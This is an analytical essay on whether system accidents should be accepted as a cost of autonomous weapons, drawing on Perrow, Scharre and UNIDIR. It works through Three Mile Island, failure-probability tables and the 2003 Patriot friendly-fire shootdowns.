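# Should system accidents be accepted as an unavoidable cost of delegating lethal tasks to autonomous weapons?

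## What is a system accident, and how could an autonomous weapon have one?

A system accident is a harmful failure that arises when several small faults in a complex system interact in a way nobody foresaw. The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed the idea in *Normal Accidents* (1984), a study of hazardous technologies such as nuclear power. He called these accidents "normal", even if they are rare, because he argued that the way some systems' parts connect will eventually produce one, however carefully people build and run the system.

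An autonomous weapon attacks targets that no person has individually chosen. If Perrow was right, and these weapons are among the systems he described, a state that delegates killing to them should expect them at some point to kill people nobody meant to kill. The dispute over whether to accept such deaths, work harder to prevent them or leave the task to humans used to be largely hypothetical. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, described a world with few if any such weapons in service. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that in November 2026, after a UN conference in Geneva had failed to open treaty negotiations, the director of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots said the technology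 had reached the battlefield.

### Autonomous weapons and human control

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs how American forces develop and use autonomous weapons, defines them as weapons that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". To engage a target is to use force against it. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the wording had changed little since the 2012 directive. The department dropped the word "human" before "operator", but it defines an operator as a person. UNIDIR uses much the same definition but warns that, because it starts at launch, it may leave out software that recommends targets beforehand, which can shape an attack as much as anything on board the weapon. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) points out that people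 still disagree about what the term covers.

A person's control over a weapon after activation varies considerably. The defence analyst Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, distinguishes three kinds.

- **Semi-autonomous:** the machine waits for a human to approve each engagement. The American HARM, a missile that homes in on radar transmissions, belongs here although it needs no human after launch. Its crew has to fire it at a particular known or likely radar, and it flies for only about four and a half minutes.
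- **Supervised:** the machine carries on unless a human stops it. The Patriot air-defence system works this way in its auto-fire mode. Once the crew has switched the battery to "ready", it fires at whatever it classes as a threat, and the crew can only interrupt.
- **Fully autonomous:** no human can step in in time. The Israeli Harpy can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours and dives into a radar when it finds one. The people who launch it know roughly where enemy radars may be, but not which one it will hit.

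The HARM and the Harpy could carry the same seeker, but a person chooses which radar the HARM attacks, while the Harpy's programming determines its target. The Department of Defense also counts supervised weapons as autonomous, so its definition covers both the Harpy and the Patriot in auto-fire mode.

### Failure, accident and unintended engagement

*Failure* is the broadest term for things going wrong. The Department of Defense defines it as any "actual or perceived degradation or loss of intended functionality", or any inability of the system to perform as its makers intended. The causes it lists include coding errors, human mistakes, jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations. A weapon can fail but still function in a very different way, and it can fail without hurting anyone.

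UNIDIR defines an *accident* as a failure that results in unintended harm to humans. Any injury caused by a power station is an accident, but an autonomous weapon is meant to injure people, so UNIDIR counts only harm to people no one meant to harm, or harm at a time or place no one intended. The Department of Defense uses the term *unintended engagement* when its forces attack people or things that their commander or operator had not meant to target, and it wants them to reduce such engagements to "acceptable levels". The term includes collateral damage only when it exceeds what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

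UNIDIR's "accident" and the department's "unintended engagement" overlap, but they don't cover all the same cases. If a munition destroys an empty civilian lorry, that is an unintended engagement but not an accident in UNIDIR's sense, because nobody was hurt. If a missile explodes on its rack and kills the ground crew, that is an accident but not really an engagement. If a drone attacks the right enemy unit a day before the war begins, that is an accident because the time was wrong, but it fits the department's term awkwardly, because that term depends on who or what the target was.

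### Perrow's theory

In most accidents, a part breaks and causes damage that an engineer could have predicted, as when a tyre bursts and the lorry leaves the road. Perrow called these component failure accidents. In a system accident, several faults, each perhaps trivial, combine to cause the harm. In *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) emphasise another difference, that the people running the system cannot make sense of a system accident as it unfolds.

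Perrow traced such accidents to two properties. One is *interactive complexity*, which means that parts affect one another in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see. Two safeguards that look independent may share a weakness, so that one event disables both. Engineers call this a common-mode failure. Scharre gives the example of the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan in 2011. An earthquake cut off grid power, and the tsunami it caused, more than 40 feet high, went over 30-foot walls and flooded 12 of the 13 backup generators. The plant's designers had prepared for an earthquake, a flood and a loss of power, but not for all three together on that scale.

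The other property is *tight coupling*, the absence of what Perrow called "slack or buffer or give" between two parts. What happens in one part immediately affects the other, so nobody has time to look, think or improvise.

A row of dominoes is tightly coupled, but anyone can see what it will do. The paperwork of a large hospital is complex, with forms that interact in ways nobody has mapped, but staff usually have a day or two to find a lost form. When a system is both complex and tightly coupled, people need time to understand what is going on and do not have it. Perrow claims that accidents in such systems are inevitable in the long run. Scharre accepts this claim but allows that an accident may be unlikely in any given period.

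### Three Mile Island

The textbook case of a system accident is the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The plant had two water circuits. Pressurized water in the primary circuit ran through the reactor core and carried off its heat. That heat boiled the water in the secondary circuit, and the steam drove the turbine.

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979 the pumps feeding the secondary circuit stopped. In Perrow's account, which Scharre retells, a leaking seal had let moisture into an unrelated system, and that shut the pumps off. NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the US nuclear regulator's summary, leaves it open whether the failure was mechanical or electrical. What followed is better established:

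- **First ten seconds.** The turbine shut down automatically. Pressure in the primary circuit rose, and a relief valve opened to let off steam. Control rods dropped into the core and stopped the chain reaction, but the radioactive material there went on giving off heat, as it does after any shutdown.
- **Emergency pumps.** These started as they should, to feed the secondary circuit, but a valve on each of the two emergency lines stood shut and no water got through. Two lights on the control panel showed this. A maintenance tag hid one, and nobody knows why the crew missed the other.
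- **13 seconds.** Pressure had fallen far enough for the relief valve to close. It stuck open. A light showed that the electric power that had opened the valve was off, and the crew concluded that the valve had shut.
- **Two minutes.** Two large pumps automatically began forcing water into the primary circuit. The operators saw a high water level in the tank that regulates pressure and took the circuit to be nearly full. Their training had taught them to avoid that, and within a few minutes they cut the flow back. Water was still pouring out through the relief valve.
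- **Eight minutes.** Someone discovered the shut emergency valves, and an operator opened them.
- **Two hours and 22 minutes** (Scharre has two hours and 20). The crew closed a backup valve behind the stuck one. More than a third of the coolant had gone, and the top of the core stood dry.

No single fault on this list explains the meltdown. The plant would have had a routine shutdown that morning if the relief valve had closed, if the crew had noticed early on that it was open, or if they had left the injection pumps running. Moisture had got into the plant's valve controls at least twice before without causing a meltdown.

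Scharre's account is imprecise about timing in ways that matter. He says a third of the water was lost within the first 13 seconds, but this took about 100 minutes. He also counts the shut emergency valves as part of the root cause, although the eight minutes they were shut did little except distract the crew. So the coupling was very tight for the first 15 seconds and fairly loose afterwards. The crew had two hours but lacked an accurate picture of the plant's condition.

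Scharre rejects the label of human error for Three Mile Island because the operators "simply could not have known better", but this is less clear than he allows. The NRC lists worker errors among the causes, along with equipment malfunctions and design problems. Some evidence supports Scharre's view, since about 100 alarms went off within minutes and no instrument measured the water level over the core. But the drain pipe below the relief valve reached 285°F, and one of the plant's procedures treated 200°F as the sign of an open valve. The crew discounted the reading because a slow leak had kept that pipe hot for some time. Several parts of the accident were familiar, but the combination was new to everyone there. The plant released so little radiation that the NRC reports no detectable effects on health. The cleanup cost about $1 billion.

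### A weapon with the same two properties

UNIDIR judged it likely that at least some autonomous weapons would be complex and tightly coupled, or would be part of larger systems that are. Their parts include sensors, software, a communications link and human operators, and they have to work in the presence of an enemy. A sensor can pick up a civilian object that resembles a target. Software can encounter a condition that nobody tested. Scharre recounts that eight American F-22 fighters lost all their onboard computers when they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. If the link drops out or a commander chooses radio silence, the operator can no longer see what the weapon is doing. Operators can also trust a display too readily.

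An invented case shows how such faults could combine. A supervised drone is hunting for air-defence radars inside a set area when the enemy jams its link. The designers foresaw jamming and reasonably programmed the drone to follow its last orders for ten minutes. In that time, an allied unit drives into the area. Since a repair, the unit's radar has transmitted slightly off its usual frequency, and the drone's software mistakes the signal for an enemy radar's. The unit has reported its move, but the report cannot reach the drone. The operator's screen still shows the last status received, which was normal, and so misleads the operator much as the relief-valve light misled the crew in Pennsylvania. The drone kills the radar's crew because the two faults coincide. Jamming alone would only have interrupted supervision for ten minutes, and with a working link the operator could have stopped an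 attack on the odd signal.

In one respect the coupling is tighter than in a reactor, because operators could still close a valve after two hours, but nobody can take back a missile that has hit. Weapons may also set one another off. UNIDIR reports that some experts worry opposing weapons could react to one another at high speed, as trading programs did in the "flash crashes" of financial markets.

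Everyone at a nuclear plant wants it to run safely, Scharre observes, but in war an enemy looks for a weapon's hidden weaknesses and triggers them on purpose, by jamming it, feeding it false data, or learning and exploiting its patterns of behavior. Williams and Yampolskiy see no new kinds of failure in autonomous weapons. They think these weapons make normal accidents worse only because a machine designed to kill will do far more harm when it malfunctions. Scharre's argument is stronger, since an enemy can adapt to each safeguard that the designers add.

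Not every autonomous weapon is complex in Perrow's sense, though. The Harpy searches only for radars, and Scharre thinks the risks of extremely simple autonomous weapons may be manageable if people use them in limited, controlled settings. More sophisticated software can handle more situations, but its users find it harder to predict which ones will make it fail.

Not every weapon accident is a system accident. If a fuse fails and the unexploded shell kills a farmer years later, that is an accident, but only one part broke, and the remedy is a better fuse. An operator who types in the wrong coordinates has made a mistake, and an enemy who seizes control of a drone and turns it on its owners has carried out an attack. Errors by neural networks, programs that learn from examples instead of following written rules, are harder to classify. Scharre cites an experiment in which such networks identified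 what looked to people like static or wavy lines as animals and other objects, with more than 99.6 per cent confidence. If a weapon fired because of one such error and nothing else had gone wrong, a single component would have failed, even if the result baffled the crew. Better components would help prevent that kind of accident, but they do much less to prevent accidents in which each part behaves roughly as its makers expected.

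Perrow described three options for systems that could fail catastrophically, in a passage that Scharre quotes: "live and die with their risks, shut them down, or radically redesign them". The argument over autonomous weapons divides along similar lines. Some writers accept system accidents as a cost of using the weapons, since choosing to operate such a system means taking on its accidents too. Others would keep reducing the accidents through testing, training and limits on where and how long a weapon may operate, and they suspect that the word "unavoidable" excuses negligence. A third group refuses to delegate the task at all. They argue that a machine should not choose whom to kill if nobody can guarantee that it won't have such accidents.

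## Why would delegating a lethal task mean accepting the machine's failures?

The fullest version of this argument is in Scharre's 2016 study of operational risk. He never sets it out step by step, but the reasoning comes to this:

1. An operator who delegates a task to an autonomous weapon gives it choices that the operator cannot foresee one by one.
2. However thoroughly people test the weapon, some of its failures will escape them.
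3. When the weapon fails, the operator may be unable to intervene in time.
4. So whoever deploys the weapon accepts that some failures will happen.

Scharre concludes that using autonomous weapons "would mean accepting the consequences of these inevitable failures". He leaves law and ethics aside and assumes a weapon that can do its job lawfully under most conditions, so his argument, if sound, applies even to a weapon that performs well nearly all the time.

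### Choices the operator cannot foresee

According to Scharre, controlling an autonomous system requires the operator to predict what it will do in the place where it will work, including when it will fail, and to be able to correct it when it does something else. Delegation deliberately gives up some of that prediction. For example, a self-driving car has to work out when to brake in city traffic because nobody can specify every such moment in advance. *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash*, a 2015 Defense One article, compares the person who launches an autonomous weapon to a passenger in a car without a steering wheel, who chooses only whether to get in.

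This is hard to deny, but the argument also requires that the weapon make some choices the operator would have refused. Scharre himself calls it a common misunderstanding that complex autonomous systems are unpredictable. They may behave predictably and safely under most conditions, but nobody can confirm how they behave under all of them. If a navy sends a torpedo to hunt submarines in an area where every submarine is hostile, the navy can't say which one the torpedo will hit, but it would have approved any of them. The chance that a weapon makes a choice its operator would have refused depends on how varied the surroundings are and how tightly the operator has limited the weapon's time and area.

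Commanders have always delegated choices they could not foresee. An officer who sends out a patrol doesn't know when the soldiers will fire or at whom. Scharre answers that soldiers can depart from their instructions. If a voice on the radio orders them to attack their own side, they will probably take it for a clumsy enemy trick, whereas a machine follows its program. That seems right, but it is a point about how machines fail, not about delegation itself.

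### Failures that escape testing

Part of the case rests on the number of errors in large software systems. Scharre cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, which rigorous testing has in some cases cut to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even at those lower rates it would contain between 2,000 and 10,000 errors, most of them presumably harmless. NASA did reduce the errors in the space shuttle's software to zero, but that software had only about 500,000 lines and the work took teams of engineers. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), a paper on automation and nuclear weapons, also treats error-free software as unrealistic outside extremely narrow applications.

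Removing every bug would not rule out system accidents, because each part may work roughly as its makers intended and an accident can still happen. Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, warn that even rigorously tested weapons may behave harmfully in real conditions. One reason, according to the Americans for Responsible Innovation policy paper *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), is that a targeting program trained in one environment can give confident but wrong answers in another, with nothing to warn the operator.

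Some safety researchers think Perrow took this too far. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability*, a paper by engineers who favour a different approach to safety, calls his theory "unnecessarily pessimistic" about people's ability to manage complexity. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, puts some of the blame on procurement, because armed forces often hand software development to contractors and limit users' input. If that is right, a ministry could prevent some failures by consulting the users who would have spotted them.

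In *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia article he wrote after the book, Perrow also concedes that none of the famous disasters of the 1980s he discusses was truly a system accident. People made large, avoidable mistakes in the Challenger space shuttle disaster, the Chernobyl reactor accident, the Exxon Valdez oil spill, and the gas leak that killed thousands at Bhopal in India. Accidents in which a single component fails are, he writes, preventable and vastly more frequent than system accidents.

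It's reasonable to believe that some failures will escape every test, but that doesn't mean most of the failures a military suffers will be of that kind.

### How much harm before someone can stop it

Scharre uses the term *damage potential* for the harm a failing weapon could do before a human can correct or stop it. Several things raise it:

- **The hazard of the task.** A weapon that drops 2,000-pound bombs is more hazardous than one with a taser. One that attacks people is more dangerous to civilians than one that attacks only tanks or radars.
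- **Time to correction.** This includes any delay in the communications link, and also the time an operator needs to realise that something is wrong and work out what to do.
- **Speed.** A brake pedal helps the supervisor of a slow self-driving car. At motorway speed in dense traffic, Scharre thinks, it gives an inattentive supervisor only the illusion of control.
- **Ammunition and reach.** A bomber with 40,000 pounds of bombs can do more harm than a small drone with a pistol, even if both are fully autonomous.

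The number of wrong attacks a faulty weapon can make is at most roughly its rate of attack multiplied by the time it takes someone to stop it, or fewer if it runs out of ammunition or targets first. A drone that carries eight missiles and attacks once every four minutes can make about three wrong attacks if its operator takes 12 minutes to notice a fault and shut it down. If the operator has lost contact with the drone, it can make eight.

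Ordinary guns can also keep firing when the gunner wants them to stop. In *Army of None*, Scharre, a former infantry soldier, describes the "runaway gun". A part called the sear normally stops a machine gun when the gunner lets go of the trigger, but if it wears down, the gun can go on firing until someone breaks the ammunition belt or the ammunition runs out. In 2007 a South African anti-aircraft gun malfunctioned on a firing range, probably for a mechanical reason, and killed nine soldiers in a neighbouring position. That gun swung towards the soldiers by chance, whereas an autonomous weapon with a comparable fault would aim at the people it fired on.

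A weapon's aiming also weakens a reassuring point in Perrow's work, that catastrophes are hard to have because so much has to go wrong together. After Bhopal, the US government counted 17 chemical releases in the United States over 20 years that had the same catastrophic potential, but the other conditions for a catastrophe were missing. The wind may carry the gas away from people, there may be no spark, or the people nearby may be out. Unlike a gas cloud, a weapon that searches for targets supplies some of these conditions itself, though a misidentified object still has to be within its reach.

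Whether an operator can intervene in time depends on the type of control. With a fully autonomous weapon, by definition, the operator can't. With a supervised weapon it varies, and Americans for Responsible Innovation argue that under realistic conditions supervision turns into rubber-stamping. Even a human who approves every attack may learn of a fault only after the weapon hits the wrong target, when they can only prevent the next error.

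### Four ways to attack a radar

Scharre compares four weapons to show what autonomy adds. Two are real, the HARM missile and the Harpy, and two are hypothetical drones that return to base after a mission. He supposes that all four run the same faulty targeting software, which mistakes friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

| Weapon | Who chooses the target | Freedom to search | Wrong targets one weapon could hit before anyone can intervene |
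|---|---|---|---|
| HARM missile | The crew, before launch | Narrow field of view, a few minutes | One |
| Harpy loitering munition | The weapon | Wide area, more than two and a half hours | One |
| Semi-autonomous drone | A controller approves each target the drone finds | Wide area, but each missile goes to an approved target | One, if the controller then spots the fault |
| Fully autonomous drone | The drone | Possibly thousands of miles, over 8 to 24 hours | As many as it has missiles |

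A HARM can hit a wrong object only if one lies in the seeker's view during the short time the seeker is active, and the crew could then choose not to fire another. A Harpy searches for hours, so it is more likely to find a wrong object. Scharre says this gives it greater damage potential, but that doesn't quite fit his own definition. Each weapon destroys one thing and itself, so a single Harpy is more likely than a HARM to hit a wrong object but wouldn't destroy more. The damage potential rises when many Harpies are in the air. If an army has launched 20 before the first one hits a civilian radar, it may be unable to recall the other 19.

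The semi-autonomous drone roams as widely as the Harpy, but when it finds a possible target, it sends the data back, perhaps with a picture of the target and its surroundings, and waits for a controller's approval. The difference therefore lies in the approval rather than the roaming. One bad approval wastes one missile, provided that the controller looks at the picture and learns from the mistake. A controller who approved everything would use up the drone's missiles almost as surely as the fully autonomous version would.

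The launch decision also changes. A crew firing a HARM can ask whether the target radar stands next to a block of flats, but someone launching a Harpy can only judge the likely harm from attacking radars in the area generally. Launching a Harpy already amounts to a decision to use force, so no one would send one on patrol. But a government could send a drone that can return to patrol a tense border before any war had begun. If that drone were fully autonomous, Scharre notes, the government might have delegated the decision to start the fighting. The drone could then do grave harm even by attacking the type of target it was built for.

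### Why rare failures add up

The argument relies on repetition to get from premises about what a weapon might do to a conclusion about what will happen. Let p be the chance that a weapon attacks in any one encounter with something it should leave alone, and let n be the number of such encounters. If the encounters are independent, the chance of no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The expected number of failures is p × n.

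Scharre uses a 1 in 10,000 chance as his example. A policymaker might consider a weapon with a 99.99 per cent safety rate fairly safe.

| Encounters (n) | Expected failures (pn) | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | As good as 100% |

The largest figure for n is plausible because a Pentagon advisory panel estimated that possible encounters between Patriot batteries and friendly aircraft in the 2003 invasion of Iraq numbered in the millions. To keep the chance of any failure below 5 per cent over a million encounters, p would have to be no more than about 1 in 20 million.

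The same table also shows that failure is not inevitable within a weapon's service life. Scharre says that failures are inevitable over a long enough period, which is true for any p above zero. But a weapon that meets only 100 objects it should spare before it is retired will most likely never make this mistake. The risk depends on the product of p and n over the weapon's actual service, and limits on where and how long it may operate reduce n directly.

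The value of p is also unlikely to stay constant. After a failure, people may stop using the weapon and repair it, which lowers p. An enemy who discovers what triggers the failure will try to cause it again, which raises p, perhaps a great deal.

### When every weapon has the same flaw

The weakest assumption is that weapons fail independently. Copies of a weapon run the same software, so a flaw in one is probably in the rest. For example, the computers on eight F-22s failed during the same flight, at the International Date Line. Scharre therefore wants militaries to consider the combined damage potential of all weapons of a type.

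In a mission with 1,000 weapons, each weapon might have an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of failing. Alternatively, there might be a 1-in-1,000 chance that a single flaw makes all 1,000 fail.

| | Independent failures | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that no weapon fails | 37% | 99.9% |
| Chance that ten or more fail | About 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1,000 |
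| Chance that all 1,000 fail | Effectively zero | 1 in 1,000 |

The two fleets have the same expected number of wrong attacks, but they are not equally safe. If failures are independent, a commander should plan for a wrong attack or two and can more or less rule out a massacre. The fleet with the shared flaw will nearly always look perfect, so a commander can't tell from its record that the weapons will fail together on the thousandth mission. John Borrie, a UNIDIR researcher whom Scharre interviewed for *Army of None*, spoke of "incidents of mass lethality".

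People are less uniform than machines. John Hawley, an Army researcher who worked on the Patriot, told Scharre that another person in the same situation would probably assess it differently. Scharre thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of soldiers would all make exactly the same mistake. This is probably true of split-second judgments, but soldiers share briefings, maps and doctrine, and a bad intelligence report can mislead a whole army at once.

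Real fleets would fall somewhere between the two columns, because a flaw does nothing until something triggers it, and the trigger may not reach every weapon. A date line would affect every weapon that crossed it, while an odd radar signal would affect only those nearby. Sameness is also useful if a commander uses the weapons a few at a time, since the first failure is a warning about all the others and one repair may fix them all. The worst case requires many weapons in action together, beyond recall, under conditions that trigger the same flaw.

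### Three meanings of "accept"

If the premises hold and the weapon is used heavily, it will sometimes attack the wrong targets. Whether the people who deploy it accept this depends on what "accept" means, and the literature uses the word in at least three senses.

To accept failures can mean to *predict* them. Hawley uses the word this way when he tells Scharre that people who turn such weapons loose must be "psychologically prepared to accept the fact that sometimes incidents will happen". It can also mean to *tolerate* failures when deciding, by judging them a risk worth taking. Scharre uses it this way when he writes that military necessity must be "quite high" to warrant accepting the risk. And it can mean to *excuse* failures afterwards, by treating them as nobody's fault.

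The numbered argument establishes only that failures are predictable. Its premises concern what operators can foresee, test and stop, not how much a failure matters or who should answer for it. A hospital that performs thousands of operations can likewise predict that some patients will die in surgery. It may decide to keep operating because the patients would do worse without surgery, but that is a further judgment and needs its own evidence. The prediction also does not excuse a surgeon who was drunk when a patient died.

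An argument that moves from predicting failures to tolerating them needs at least two more premises. The first is that those who deploy the weapon know about the failures and go ahead anyway, which would show that they do in fact tolerate them. The second is a premise about value that would show they are right to do so, for instance that the weapon brings benefits that outweigh the expected harm and that no safer means would bring them.

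People who oppose autonomous weapons must also accept some failures, since human processes fail too. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, argues that a commander who rejects a more precise machine for a more familiar but less discriminating human process also accepts foreseeable harm "for the sake of moral safety". The argument has force where the machine really is more precise, but Filler grants that the machine would be less proven. The commander would need to know how much less.

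In *Army of None*, Scharre calls the comparison between human and machine error rates a red herring. He asks how much damage a failure could cause and "can we live with that risk?" He also rejects the choice between humans and machines, because a weapon can use automation for precision and still leave the decision to attack with a person. If that combination works, the commander in Filler's example has a third option, but may not have it if an enemy has jammed the link. Scharre goes too far in dismissing error rates, though. The table above needs a value for p, and if p is much higher for humans, the decision should take that into account alongside the worst case.

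Excusing a failure requires a different premise, that nobody could reasonably have prevented it. This has to be shown for the particular accident. A general forecast that some failures will happen isn't enough, because each of those failures could still be someone's fault. Perrow says that in the purest kind of system accident nobody did anything seriously wrong, so an excuse might be justified in those cases. But somebody has to show that the accident was of that kind, and Perrow warns that investigators often have an interest in the answer. He usually complains that they blame the operators to protect the design. A ministry could avoid blame even more easily if it were allowed to call the failure an unavoidable system accident.

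Scharre is not entirely consistent about responsibility. In the 2016 study, he holds the commander responsible for what an autonomous weapon does, but in the Defense One article he allows that operators could in some cases justifiably say that a weapon's unexpected action wasn't their fault. UNIDIR treats the danger of unforeseen harm as broader than the question of who is responsible for a machine's attack.

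### Live with it, shut it down or redesign it

Perrow, whose theory gives the argument much of its authority, thought people could shut down or redesign a system instead of putting up with its accidents. According to the encyclopedia article, a redesign would have to make the parts interact in simpler, more linear ways and put more slack between them, so that a failure cannot spread. He expected this to make the system somewhat less efficient.

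Perrow judged technologies by comparing their potential for catastrophe with the cost of doing without them. Ohio University's *Book Review* of *Normal Accidents* describes his chart, which sorts technologies into three groups. He would have abandoned nuclear power and nuclear weapons, which had high catastrophic potential and, in his view, cheap alternatives. He would have restricted some shipping and DNA research. He would have tolerated and improved chemical plants, air traffic control and mining, because their risks were lower or their alternatives more expensive. These groupings depend heavily on estimates of what the alternatives cost, and many readers will disagree with where he put nuclear power.

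Autonomous weapons would fall at different points on such a chart. By catastrophic potential Perrow meant harms such as killing hundreds of people at once. One stray Harpy falls far short of that, but a large fleet with a shared flaw might not. The cost of alternatives also varies. In 2016 Scharre thought the case for supervised missile defences was clear, since an attack by many missiles at once could overwhelm human operators, and more than 30 countries had acquired such systems. He found the value of fully autonomous weapons for attack much less clear, because a person in a nearby vehicle could often still approve targets over a short-range link. He called the value of fully autonomous weapons that target people "questionable, at best". A defender loses little by taking a moment to approve a shot at someone on foot.

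Perrow (2011), in *Fukushima and the inevitability of accidents*, still held that regulation and preparation could not rule out catastrophe, and that people should therefore ask whether some industrial systems ought to exist at all. He also thought it mattered who bore the risk. In the encyclopedia article, he called risks to a system's operators perhaps bearable, risks to innocent bystanders less so, and risks to future generations least of all. An army that counts only its own losses from a failing weapon would get a different answer from the chart than the people who live where the weapon is searching. On the last page of *Normal Accidents*, partly reproduced on CAIDA's *normal accidents* page, Perrow feared that people would accept, as a preconception, that "military superiority and private profits are worth the risks".

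## What do friendly-fire shootdowns by air defences show?

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. These are among the best-documented deaths from a highly automated weapon. Scharre presents both shootdowns as normal accidents, but the official inquiries list many correctable causes, including one that the US military had already seen in exercises.

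### Where the automatic mode came from

A Patriot battery in automatic mode fires unless an operator stops it, whereas in semi-automatic mode an operator has to authorise each engagement. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, which the US Army deployed briefly in the 1970s to defend against nuclear missiles. Safeguard's designers expected it to fight at the edge of space during a nuclear war, when commanders would tolerate very high risks. The Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft fly and a radar track is easier to misread.

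Hawley, an engineering psychologist, worked on early studies that found the Patriot's automatic mode unsuitable against aircraft. When the army fielded the system in 1984, it told crews not to use that mode. But in the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic to shoot at Iraqi Scuds because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to control each step of an engagement. There were anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft, but no shootdowns. The army came home very confident in the system, then assigned less experienced crews and gave them less training. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning against relying on the automatic mode, but he says he "got nowhere".

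### The Tornado

The Tornado was returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. Scharre dates its loss to 24 March, but the British Ministry of Defence's summary, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), gives 2348 hours on 22 March, which was 2.48 a.m. on 23 March in Kuwait.

A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when the Tornado began its descent. The Patriot's computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, the kind that homes in on radars, and the display showed it coming straight at the battery. The battery then sent an IFF (identification friend or foe) query, a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically, but got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired, killing both airmen instantly.

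People made this decision. According to Scharre, the Patriot was in a semi-autonomous mode and the operator approved the shot. When the ministry describes the battery as operating "autonomously", it means that the battery was largely cut off from its headquarters.

The British board of inquiry found a long list of contributory factors:

- **Classification rules.** The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The board thought they should have been much tighter, given what Iraq was known to have.
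- **The transponder.** It had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The ground crew had checked it before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered a single query during the whole mission.
- **Missing codes.** The battery could send encrypted IFF queries, known as Mode 4. Nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted version that all coalition aircraft used.
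- **Communications.** The battery's equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider picture of the airspace.
- **Training.** The army taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Had this crew waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.
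- **Routes.** The planners who wrote the procedures for returning aircraft had not allowed for where the Patriots were.

Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the shootdown had no single cause. US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules. It found no negligence and disciplined nobody, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

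### The F-16 and the F/A-18

Shortly afterwards, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy missile site and fired at it, disabling the radar but hurting nobody. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* dates this to 24 March, and Scharre dates it to the day after the Tornado shootdown. The two agree if the Tornado shootdown is dated by local time, to 23 March. The pilot chose to fire, though an automated system's lock-on had alarmed him.

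After a Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before the system fired again. In Hawley's account, they left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so no missile could launch until someone returned them to ready.

On 2 April, near Karbala, a Patriot system showed an incoming ballistic missile. Hawley says the track was false and came from electromagnetic interference with the radar. The tactical director at the battalion command post gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. In that mode, the system fired once a launcher was ready. The interceptor, a PAC-3, carries its own seeker and destroys its target by hitting it. Since there was no ballistic missile, it apparently homed in on the F/A-18 of Lieutenant Nathan White, who was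 flying back to his carrier.

In the terms used here, this was a supervised engagement. Humans could have stopped it, and a human order triggered it, but nobody decided to shoot at that aircraft. The precaution adopted after the first shootdown had created a new way to fire by mistake.

Central Command's investigators gave a different account, according to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). They found that one battery mistook the jet itself for a missile and told the command centre, which marked the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later another battery, nearer the front, made the same mistake and concluded that it was under attack. Each report made the others look more credible. NBC News adds that the command centre ordered the second battery to launch status and that this "violated" proper procedures, but it doesn't say how.

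In both accounts, a change of launcher status led to a launch. The accounts differ on where the track came from, which affects how much anyone could have foreseen. It would be hard to predict that interference would produce a phantom missile and that the interceptor would then find a real aircraft. If the batteries instead mistook a jet for a missile, they repeated an error that another Patriot had made eleven days earlier. Scharre reports that army investigators never determined why the interceptor hit the F/A-18.

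An army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the engagement after launch. Hawley thought the recommendation relied on hindsight, since the crews had done what the army trained them to do. Central Command took no disciplinary action.

### What the numbers measure

The usual figure is that two of the Patriot's 11 engagements in the war, or 18 per cent, were fratricides. Army investigators called that rate unacceptable. Neither the total nor the percentage appears in the public summary by the Defense Science Board (2005), the Pentagon advisory panel that reviewed the Patriot's performance. The panel counted nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles, eight of them successful and the ninth probably so. Adding the two fratricides gives 11. Hawley calls all 11 "ballistic missile engagements", which cannot be right, because the Patriot that killed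 the Tornado's crew had classified their aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, not a ballistic missile.

The same two shootdowns look very different against other totals.

| Out of all... | Shootdowns | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot engagements | 2 of 11 | 18% |
| Coalition flights | 2 of 41,000 | About 1 in 20,000 |
| Possible sightings of a friendly aircraft by a Patriot battery | 2 of "millions" | About 1 in a million, or lower |

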